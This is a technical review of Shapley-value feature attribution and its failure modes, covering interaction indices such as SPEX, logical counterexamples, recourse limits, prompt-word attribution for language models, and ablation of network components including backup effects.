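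They illustrate it with 11 workers. Each contributes 1, a job needs at least two people, and every pair on the job loses 0.2 through friction. A team of five produces 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3, but the full team has 55 pairs and produces 11 − 11 = 0, so every worker's Shapley value is 0. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the actual 1 and −0.2. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to every worker and every pair, because a lone worker produces nothing and the pairs must share the full team's total of 0. If friction is 0.1, it gives each pair a positive score of 0.1, although every pair still loses output through friction.

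Faith-Shap also needs $2^n$ coalition values for an exact answer, but its regression works well with a sample of them. For movie reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap needed 887 model runs to reach a set accuracy, against 2,781 for the Shapley-Taylor index and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. The number of terms is still a problem, because a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

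### Finding the few interactions that matter

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing all these groups. One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) writes the coalition values as a sum with one term for each set $T$ of words:

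$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

Each term changes sign whenever someone adds or removes a word in $T$, and $F(T)$ is its size. This is a Fourier transform, and it gives another view of what the Shapley value leaves out:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\ |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

Shapley values don't depend on $F(S)$ when $S$ has an even number of members. Apart from a constant, the AND and OR games differ only in $F(\{1,2\})$, which is 1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR, so the players get the same scores in both games. In the exclusive-or game, $F(\{1,2\})$ is the only nonzero term besides the constant, so both players score 0.

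There are $2^n$ terms, but for language models most seem to be close to 0. SPEX finds the large ones by running the model on texts with carefully chosen words masked. The masking patterns group the terms, and if large terms are rare, a typical group contains at most one. SPEX then shifts the patterns. Whether a shift flips the sign of the large term depends on which words are in $T$, so the sequence of signs identifies $T$. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, to identify $T$ despite interference from the small terms. It then subtracts the terms it has found and repeats the search.

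SPEX's computing time grows roughly in proportion to $s \times d \times n$, where $s$ is the number of large terms, $d$ is the size of the largest set, and $n$ is the number of words. Checking every set of up to $d$ words takes time that grows like $n^d$. At its standard settings, SPEX still requires about 16,000 model runs for the shortest texts and 43,000 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000 words.

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are masked. They used

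$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S (\hat v(S) - v(S))^2}{\sum_S (v(S) - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the prediction and $\bar v$ is the average output. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. If we predict each coalition's value by adding up Shapley values, $R^2$ is 1/3 for the AND and OR games and −1 for the exclusive-or game.

The tests included movie reviews, where the players were words, and HotpotQA, where they were sentences. Answering a HotpotQA question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. The linear regression in the table gives each player one number, as SHAP does, but weights all coalitions equally.

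| Input | SHAP | Linear regression | Shapley-Taylor (pairs) | Faith-Shap (pairs) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | −0.30 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | – | −19.14 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | −0.31 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

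(A dash means that the method was too slow to run.)

The comparison that makes SHAP look terrible is somewhat unfair to it. Random masking hides about half of a long text, while the Shapley regression puts most of its weight on coalitions that are almost empty or almost full. Faith-Shap uses the same weights, which may explain its result of −19.14. Kang and colleagues themselves call SHAP's decline unsurprising, since its scores only have to add up to the full output. The linear regression is a better baseline for judging what interactions add. SPEX's gain over it is large for short HotpotQA inputs (0.87 against 0.38) and modest for long ones (0.63 against 0.53).

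Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a wrong answer. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For another model, Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative effects to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The deletion result is better evidence than the plausible interpretation of the trolley interaction, because it tests what the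 explanation implies.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using a pattern in the large terms. When a set of words had a large term, the sets with one word fewer also had large terms more than 80% of the time. The method runs the language model on randomly masked texts and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and they are good at building up large interactions from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough.

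ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many model runs, and was 15–25% more faithful than a linear model. With few model runs, SPEX itself often did no better than the linear model. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model. They treated the 96 heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B as players and used the results to decide which to remove. The reduced models answered more history questions correctly than models reduced with a linear method.

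The evidence that interactions build on smaller ones comes from only 20 inputs in each of two tasks, with fairly small models. When Butler and colleagues simulated large interactions without smaller ones inside them, the trees did poorly. The exclusive-or game has this structure, with a term for the pair and none for either player. So ProxySPEX may work poorly in some of the cases where Shapley values mislead most.

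Interactions are also harder to read and check than a list of scores. Each HotpotQA question comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer it, and the interactions SPEX found matched these labels better than Faith-Shap's did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the labels are a flat list. A match can show that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it correctly described how the model combined them.

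### When one score per player is enough

The usual defence of the Shapley value is that any summary must lose something. Nobody could read the million coalition values of a 20-player game, and the regression result shows that the Shapley value is, in one sense, the best summary with one number per player. Tian and colleagues add that the dimension count covers every possible game, while games from real data and models may have much more structure.

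SPEX's results support the point about structure but weaken the argument from brevity. For the longest reviews, SPEX used 82 terms on average, far fewer than one per word, and still predicted the output better than the linear regression. An explanation can therefore be short and include interactions if it doesn't have to score every word.

One score per player hides little when a game is nearly additive, meaning that the dividends of all groups of two or more players are small. If those dividends are all 0, the scores of any coalition's members add up to its value, and leave-one-out gives the same scores as the Shapley value. With two players, each player's Shapley value is what that player achieves alone plus half the joint dividend, while the leave-one-out score adds the whole joint dividend.

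Changing the scale of a model's output can make a game additive. If a model multiplies features that are always positive, the logarithm of its output is a sum with one term per feature, so explaining the logarithm with interventional values removes the interaction. This doesn't work for the example from Kumar and colleagues because its features can be negative.

A researcher can also measure how close a game is to additive by masking random sets of players and checking how well a linear regression predicts the output. The regression accounted for 84% of the variation for the shortest movie reviews but only 38% for the shortest HotpotQA inputs, so no list of scores for single sentences could have accounted for most of the variation on those HotpotQA inputs.

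## Does a high score mean that the model relied on the feature?

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, and income has the largest SHAP score. A reviewer might conclude that the model uses income, that a different income would have changed the decision, that the model needs income data to be accurate, or that it is biased against people on low incomes. These are four separate claims, and each has a more direct test than a Shapley value:

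| Question | Direct test |
|---|---|
| Does the model use the feature at all? | Look for any input where changing only this feature changes the output |
| Would changing it change this decision? | Change it for this applicant and run the model again |
| Could the developers drop it? | Train a model without it and compare the errors |
| Is the model biased? | Compare decisions and errors across groups, or change only the protected trait |

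A SHAP score is a share of the difference between one output and the average output, so it doesn't directly answer any of these questions. It comes closest to answering the first, because an exact interventional score other than 0 proves that the model uses the feature for some inputs, though not necessarily for the one under review. A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove this. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

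### A decisive feature with a score of 0

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, test SHAP scores against a definition of relevance from logic. Take an input $x$ and fix a set $T$ of its features. The set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take:

$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_T = x_T$$

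A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. If someone changes the prediction by changing no more features than necessary, every feature they change is relevant.

One of their examples is a classifier with two yes-or-no features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4:

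| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 3. The first feature is sufficient on its own, because the output is 3 whenever $x_1 = 1$. The second feature is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the coalition values are:

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| $x_1$ | 3 |
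| $x_2$ | 3.5 |
| Both | 3 |

The first feature settles the prediction, but its score is 0 because it adds 0.5 if it enters first and subtracts 0.5 if it enters second. The second feature is irrelevant but gets all the credit, with a score of 0.5, because it adds 1 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, looked for such cases in all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. In 4%, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a non-zero score and a relevant one a score of 0. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because a function is counted if even one of its 16 inputs has the fault. Of the roughly one million inputs across all the functions, at most 10%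 had the first fault and at most 0.5% had the second.

The first fault was more common in most of the models fitted to data. Huang and Marques-Silva found it for 151 of 768 inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In five other models, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

### What the counterexamples refute

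Huang and Marques-Silva reject the reply that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things and so need not agree. They say they would be mystified if anyone could give such scores a meaning that didn't mislead people.

But the scores do have a fairly clear meaning. In the example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ rules out class 0 and raises the average output from 2.5 to 3.5. Once $x_1$ is known, learning $x_2$ changes nothing. The score of 0.5 is the average of these two effects. A more realistic case from the meningitis tree is a patient over five years old from a rural area with no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). Age and area are enough for the tree to predict meningitis, so the absence of petechiae is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.14, compared with 0.04 for the area. That seems reasonable as a statement about averages, because the absence of petechiae makes a diagnosis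 less likely when the other features are unknown. But a doctor who read the score as a reason to doubt this prediction would misunderstand how the tree works.

The counterexamples refute a popular description of Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets 0. The null player axiom guarantees 0 only for a feature that doesn't change the value of any coalition it joins. In the example, $x_2$ changes a coalition's value from 2.5 to 3.5, so it isn't a null player, even though it has no influence on this prediction in the everyday sense.

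Relevance also has drawbacks as a standard. A feature counts as relevant whether it matters for half of all combinations or for one in a million. The definition also covers combinations that never occur in real data. In a large network, some strange combination can probably flip almost any prediction, so nearly every feature might be relevant.

### Repairing the coalition value

In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) argue that the fault lies in using the average output as the coalition value, and they no longer blame the Shapley value itself. They propose replacements for the average. One is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in $S$ are fixed. Another is 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature example, the probability gives scores of 1/2 and 0, and the sufficiency value gives 1 and 0, so both credit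 only the feature that is sufficient on its own.

Part of the original problem was that averaging treats class numbers as quantities. If the classes are three diseases, an average of 2.5 means nothing, and renumbering them would change the scores. People who use SHAP on a classifier usually explain the probability of one class, which is close to the first repair. But the problem can also occur when the outputs are quantities. Létoffé and colleagues give a regression tree with the values −0.5, 1.5, 1 and 1 in place of 0, 4, 3 and 3. For the input (1, 1), the first feature again scores 0, and the second scores 1/4.

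With the sufficiency value, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. But computing these scores is NP-hard for some kinds of classifier whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute, so no known method is fast in every case. The scores also lose information, because they are never negative and no longer divide up the model's output.

The probability version takes much less computation. It applies the existing SHAP software to a model that outputs only whether the prediction is the same as before. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and the new version never did.

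That test used trees with more than two classes, though, and the cheap repair changes nothing essential for yes-or-no models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, have a function of three features that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. One can think of it as a hiring rule that judges men by test A and women by test B. With all eight combinations equally likely, the ordinary scores for two male applicants are:

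| Applicant | Output | Sex | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man who passes both tests | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Man who passes only test B | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

For the first man, sex is relevant but has a score of 0. It is relevant because knowing that he is male and passed test A is sufficient for the prediction. The score is also 0 in the probability version, since "same prediction" and "hired" mean the same thing here. The sufficiency value gives sex 1/6, test A 2/3 and test B 1/6. This is the A-B-C game from the first section, with test A as the indispensable player. For the second man, test B is irrelevant but has a score of 1/8.

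### Would changing the feature change the output?

Rejected applicants often want recourse, meaning a change they could make to get a different decision. Kumar and colleagues show that a SHAP score can mislead them even when the model has only one feature. The model is

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2,$$

and $x$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in the data. The average of $(x-1)^2$ is then 2, so the average output is 0. At $x = 1$, the output is 2, and the feature gets the whole difference, a score of +2. A large positive score seems to recommend more of the feature. But $x = 1$ is the top of the curve, so raising $x$ to 2 lowers the output to 1, and lowering $x$ to 0 does the same.

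The score doesn't determine whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. The output and the score are both 1.75 at $x = 0.5$ and at $x = 1.5$, but a small increase in $x$ raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. This example has no interactions or correlated features, so reporting interactions or choosing between conditional and interventional values wouldn't help.

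*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this problem is general. The result covers every attribution method that is linear and complete, which is the paper's term for satisfying efficiency. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks.

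The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. The interventional score of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)].$$

The first term depends on the function's value at a single point, and the second on its average over the data. Neither depends on whether the function is rising or falling at that point. So one can choose any behaviour for $f_j$ near the input, then change its values far from the input until the average gives any desired score, which means a function that rises at the input can get the same score as one that falls there.

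Any rule that uses the scores to guess whether the output would rise has some probability $q$ of answering "rise" for the scores these two models share. It is right with probability $q$ about the rising model and $1-q$ about the falling one. The two probabilities add up to 1, the same total as tossing a coin without looking at the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues derive similar limits for recourse and for detecting spurious features, meaning features that a model shouldn't use.

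This worst-case result shows that scores alone can't guarantee a correct answer for a rich class of models, but it doesn't show how often they mislead in practice. It also doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear. In that case, dividing a feature's interventional score by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the feature's coefficient, which is exactly the effect of a small change. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a neural network, so its scores need some other check before anyone acts on them.

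Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task concretely and then running the model on the relevant inputs. For an applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help, this means getting the model's output at several higher incomes. Testing one feature takes only a few runs. Combinations of changes can require far more, since ten possible values for each of six features make a million inputs, but even a partial search directly tests whether the changes it covers would help.

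### Can the developers drop the feature?

Statisticians often want to know which features carry information about an outcome across a population. The value of a coalition $S$ is then how much knowing its features reduces prediction error. Verdinelli and Wasserman, who object to splitting credit among perfect copies, also question whether Shapley's axioms suit this task at all.

They first object to averaging over all coalitions. In a game, every coalition is a group that might really form, but most subsets of features make poor models that nobody would use, so it isn't clear why a feature's importance should depend on them. They also see no reason to expect importance to add up, as efficiency requires, especially when features interact. They question what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. A leave-one-out score is easier to interpret because it is the increase in squared error when the feature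 is removed. They also note that estimating Shapley values accurately can require refitting the model thousands of times.

Correlation can make a Shapley value too large as well as too small. Suppose ten features are always equal, each with a variance of 1, and the outcome is the sum of the first nine. The outcome's variance is 81, and any one feature predicts it perfectly. All ten features therefore get a Shapley value of 8.1, including the tenth, which plays no part in the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman use a case like this to show that a feature can get a large Shapley value even when the outcome has no functional relationship with it.

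Perfect copies are an extreme case, but the same thing happens with moderate correlation. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, simulated two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome proportional to the first. The second feature, which adds nothing once the first is known, still got a clearly non-zero score. The exact values are easy to work out if the outcome equals the first feature and both features have a variance of 1:

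| Measure | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0 |
| Normalized leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |

The second feature predicts 36% of the variance if it enters first and adds nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18. Leave-one-out gives the first feature 0.64, because the second can partly replace it. The normalized version, which Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend, divides that score by the part of the first feature's variance that the second can't predict, which is also 0.64, so the first feature scores 1.

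Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own. A feature should score 0 if and only if the best prediction doesn't depend on it, the score shouldn't depend on how the feature is correlated with the others, and in a linear model the score should equal the squared coefficient. One measure that satisfies all three is the score leave-one-out would give if the feature were independent of the rest, but computing it requires predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely or never occur. They call this trade-off a Faustian bargain. In one of their simulations, the measure was badly wrong for that reason, which is partly why they settle for normalized leave-one-out, even though correlation can still distort it in non-linear models.

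Reyero Lobo and colleagues think that the second of these axioms is too strict. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap, and someone who wants to know what each adds to a price estimate may want both scores to be lower because of the overlap. They propose a single minimal axiom:

$$\psi_j = 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

A feature's importance $\psi_j$ should be 0 exactly when the feature $X_j$ adds no information about the outcome $Y$ beyond the other features $X_{-j}$. Shapley values fail this test, as the 0.18 shows. If a measure passes, researchers can use existing statistical tests to control how often they declare a useless feature important.

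The minimal axiom seems right for choosing which features to keep, or for scientists looking for features with information that the others lack. It would be wrong for someone who can't be sure of having the other features. If the first feature may be missing, the second is worth collecting, and 0.18 is a reasonable indication of that. The axiom also requires that no feature is an exact function of the others, because otherwise perfect copies would all score 0, as they do with leave-one-out.

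### Is the model biased?

The hiring rule with two tests shows why a score of 0 for a protected trait doesn't prove that the model ignored the trait. For the man who passed both tests, sex scored 0, although the rule uses a different test for each sex. For the man who passed only test B, changing his sex would turn a rejection into an offer, and sex scored −1/4. An auditor who looked only at applicants who passed both tests would see nothing wrong.

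Group averages don't settle whether the rule is biased either. With all combinations equally likely, it hires half of the men and half of the women. There is no bias if bias means unequal hiring rates, but every decision is biased if bias means applying different standards to men and women. An auditor has to choose a definition first, and can then test for bias directly by comparing hiring rates or rerunning the model with the other sex. A Shapley value can at most suggest where to look. Even a large score doesn't prove bias, because a feature can have a large effect for a legitimate reason.

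### Do the scores help people decide?

A score that fails these tests might still be useful if it helped people make better decisions. The most direct evidence comes from the fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which found that explanations made participants more confident but not reliably more accurate. Each of the 37 participants reviewed cases with different versions of the Shapley value and with no explanation, in random order and without knowing which version they saw. Only five were professional fraud analysts, although many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases came from a private set of card payments and four public datasets on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

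The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short written reasons. Participants could also look up the raw data. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 times those with no explanation, for the usual interventional values, to 1.19 times, for a version that draws each missing feature independently. The standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 and 0.8 to 1.7, so neither difference is convincing. No version shortened the typical review, and a version with a baseline of zeros made it 16% longer. The accuracy of the model's own score mattered far more. People were much more likely to be wrong when the model was, so the explanations evidently didn't help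 them notice its mistakes.

The study also casts doubt on the usual ways of choosing an explanation method, since none of the standard measures predicted that participants would find explanations clearer or feel more confident. Researchers often prefer methods that concentrate the credit on a few features, or whose top features restore the model's confidence fastest when added back to an empty input. The version that takes its baselines only from records with particular outputs did best on both measures, but the odds that participants called its explanations clear were only 0.68 times the average. Those odds were highest, at 1.52 times the average, for the version that draws each missing feature independently, even though this creates many impossible inputs.

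To produce scores quickly, the study used neural networks trained to approximate each version of the Shapley value. Confidence rose most with conditional values and with a version that uses counterfactual baselines, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction. The networks approximated these two versions worst, picking the same top feature as a slower, more accurate method only 63% of the time for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual ones. This makes the rise in confidence more worrying, because people clearly can become more confident when they see scores that are often wrong even as estimates of the Shapley value. The study can't show whether better approximations would have helped.

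## What do Shapley values show about a language model's prompt and its internal parts?

Researchers have used Shapley values to score how much the words in a prompt and the components inside a language model contribute to its answer. To do this, they have to run the model with some words or components removed, and the model may respond to the gaps as well as to what remains.

### Turning a changed answer into a number

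The coalition value has to be a number, but a language model usually returns text. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, get a number by comparing answers:

1. Split the prompt into $n$ words or longer pieces, and record the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make $n$ shorter prompts, each with one piece deleted, and add a random sample of prompts with other sets of pieces deleted.
3. Record the model's answer to each of these prompts, and measure how similar it is to the original answer.
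4. For each piece, take the average similarity for prompts that include it and subtract the average for prompts that don't. Then rescale the results.

The similarity in step 3 compares the words in the two answers, giving less weight to common words. It is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. This is a crude measure of meaning. With unweighted word counts, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.89. A word in the prompt that reverses the answer can therefore get a lower score than one that only makes the model rephrase it.

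Step 4 also doesn't calculate the Shapley value. If the sample includes every possible prompt, the difference between the two averages is the Banzhaf value, a semivalue that gives all coalitions equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives all coalition sizes equal weight. In the A-B-C game from the first section, the Banzhaf value gives A 3/4 and B and C 1/4 each, which adds up to 5/4 for a result worth 1. If the random sample in step 2 is empty, TokenSHAP ranks the words exactly as leave-one-out does.

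Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores can't distinguish original words from inserted ones, so that last gap must come from chance or a quirk of the test, which could also explain about half of TokenSHAP's gap.

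Another difficulty is that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the Shapley axioms are not guaranteed to hold. For example, a word with no influence can get a nonzero score because the model happened to answer differently on two runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out this problem and proposes several ways to adapt the calculation. Using the probability of a particular next token as the coalition value avoids both the randomness and the need to compare texts. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) used such probabilities to check models' explanations of their own answers.

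### Two flights and a line of underscores

*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) studied language models that stand in for customers in market research. A rewrite in November 2026 extended it to current models. In the main example, Flight A costs \$200 and takes 5 hours, Flight B costs \$350 and takes 2 hours, and the model must answer with a single letter. The coalition value is the log-odds of answering A, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The players are the prompt's 49 words, values and line breaks, and an underscore replaces each missing word.

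For Meta's model Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit, ignoring sign. An equal split among all 49 players would give them 8.2%. The highest-scoring player was the "B." at the end of the instruction. Mohammadi reports each score alongside the effect of adding the word to a prompt of underscores and the effect of removing it from the full prompt:

| Player | Shapley value | Added alone | Leave-one-out |
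|---|---|---|---|
| "\$200" (price of A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (time of A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "\$350" (price of B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (time of B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." (in the instruction) | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

Positive numbers favor Flight A. The price of Flight B has a small negative Shapley value, which suggests that it hardly matters and slightly favors B. But in the full prompt, that price pushes the model towards A by 1.50, as one would expect of a high price.

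The two numbers differ because removing many words from a prompt changes the question. If "\$350" is one of the few words left among the underscores, a reader can't tell what costs \$350 or what the choice is. "B." has a large effect on its own, probably because it is then the only answer in the prompt. Shapley values weight every coalition size equally, so about half of each word's score comes from prompts in which most of the other words are missing. Mohammadi accepts that the model is extrapolating when it responds to such unfamiliar text.

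The low share for prices and times therefore doesn't mean the model ignores them. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models in the study gave the better flight a probability above 0.9. The efficiency axiom helps explain the low share, since much of the credit has to go to the words that make the prompt a question rather than a page of underscores.

The result also depends on how the prompt is divided into players. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the typical share of the prices and times was 19.1% when every word was a player. It rose to 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped words into ten phrases, and to 64.7% when the four values were separate players and everything else was a single player. Changing the placeholder or the scale had much less effect, with shares between 16.4% and 24.6%. The same caution applies to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026),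 which divides credit between the tokens of a question and those of an image to test whether a model uses the image.

Mohammadi's second game avoids broken prompts because every coalition is a complete question. Its players are ten small edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at" or adding a blank line, and a \$150 change in the price of Flight A. These 11 players form only 2,048 coalitions, so the Shapley values are exact. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits combined got more credit than the price change in half of the 16 versions of the flight question. For two Gemma models from Google, the price change got more credit than the ten edits combined in three quarters of the versions.

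These results are much better evidence that uninformative details sway the models, because the edits don't change the options. Simple tests without Shapley values also support this conclusion. Inserting four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, so Flight A became its more likely answer.

An average over wordings can still hide large or opposing effects in individual wordings. Putting "only" before the price of Flight A raised the probability of choosing A in 347 of the 1,024 possible wordings, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. The Shapley value of "only" was 0.03. In the word game, the sentence "You are a consumer" received about 1% of the credit, yet adding it to the prompt lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose Flight A from 0.915 to 0.562.

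### Finding the parts that a network needs

Researchers study a network's components by ablating them, which means replacing a component's output with something that carries no information about the current input. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used ablation to compute Shapley values for parts of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The players were the network's 17,216 filters, each a group of artificial neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The coalition value was the network's accuracy, and the baseline for each missing filter was its average output.

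They estimated the scores by removing filters from the complete network one at a time, in random orders. Two shortcuts reduced the computation. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, they counted the remaining filters' contributions in that order as 0. They also kept a confidence interval for each filter's score and stopped sampling a filter once its interval lay clearly above or below the 100th-highest score. The second shortcut borrows from multi-armed bandit methods, which focus sampling on the options whose ranking is still uncertain. In a smaller network, it reduced the samples needed for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000.

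Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The scores also identified filters to remove as a repair:

| Problem | Filters removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in classifying gender from faces | Those that lowered accuracy most | Accuracy for black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% |
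| Attacks that alter images imperceptibly | The 16 that helped the attacks most | Attack success fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and normal accuracy fell from 74% to 67% |

The first repair used a different network. Ghorbani and Zou chose its filters by their effect on the same collection of faces, so the improvement might be smaller on new faces. They also warn that the second repair wouldn't stop new attacks designed for the modified network, but attacks designed for other networks became less successful, by 37% on average.

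Similar experiments work on language models. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 subnetworks, called experts, in Mixtral 8x7B, a model that sends each token to only a few of them. They calculated the scores on simple arithmetic, then tested the model on school maths problems with some experts removed. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring one reduced it by about as much. With the top 40 removed, the model solved none of the problems. These results support the ranking, especially because the scores came from a different task. But they don't show that the top 40 experts do the maths, because the model would also fail if removing them left it unable to process language.

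When Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters specific to one kind of image, such as zebras, they first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 highest-scoring filters that remained badly damaged the network's ability to recognize that kind of image but left its overall accuracy intact. A search for the components behind a harmful behaviour would need a similar control, because efficiency also gives credit to parts that the model needs for everything it does.

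### When later parts make up for a missing one

Researchers who use ablation assume that the rest of the network works as before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that this assumption fails in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, which the last step turns into a score for every possible next token. Researchers can measure a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the final score of the chosen token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

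On 1,209 factual prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the layer's output. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the chosen token's score. Some late layers that normally lower this score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together made up about 70% of the lost score. These backups appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that an earlier hypothesis had proposed as their cause.

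Suppose a primary component adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a backup adds nothing unless the primary is missing. The coalition value is 0 with neither component and 1 whenever the primary is present. The backup alone gives 0.7 if it restores 70% of the primary's effect, and 1 if it works perfectly, which makes this the OR game.

| Measure | Perfect backup: primary | Perfect backup: backup | 70% backup: primary | 70% backup: backup |
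|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect in the normal run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Leave-one-out underrates the primary and misses the backup, which is a serious weakness in safety work. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score for "safety heads" that measures how much the probability of refusing a harmful request falls when researchers ablate one attention head. A head with a good backup would score close to 0, even if it normally produces the refusal.

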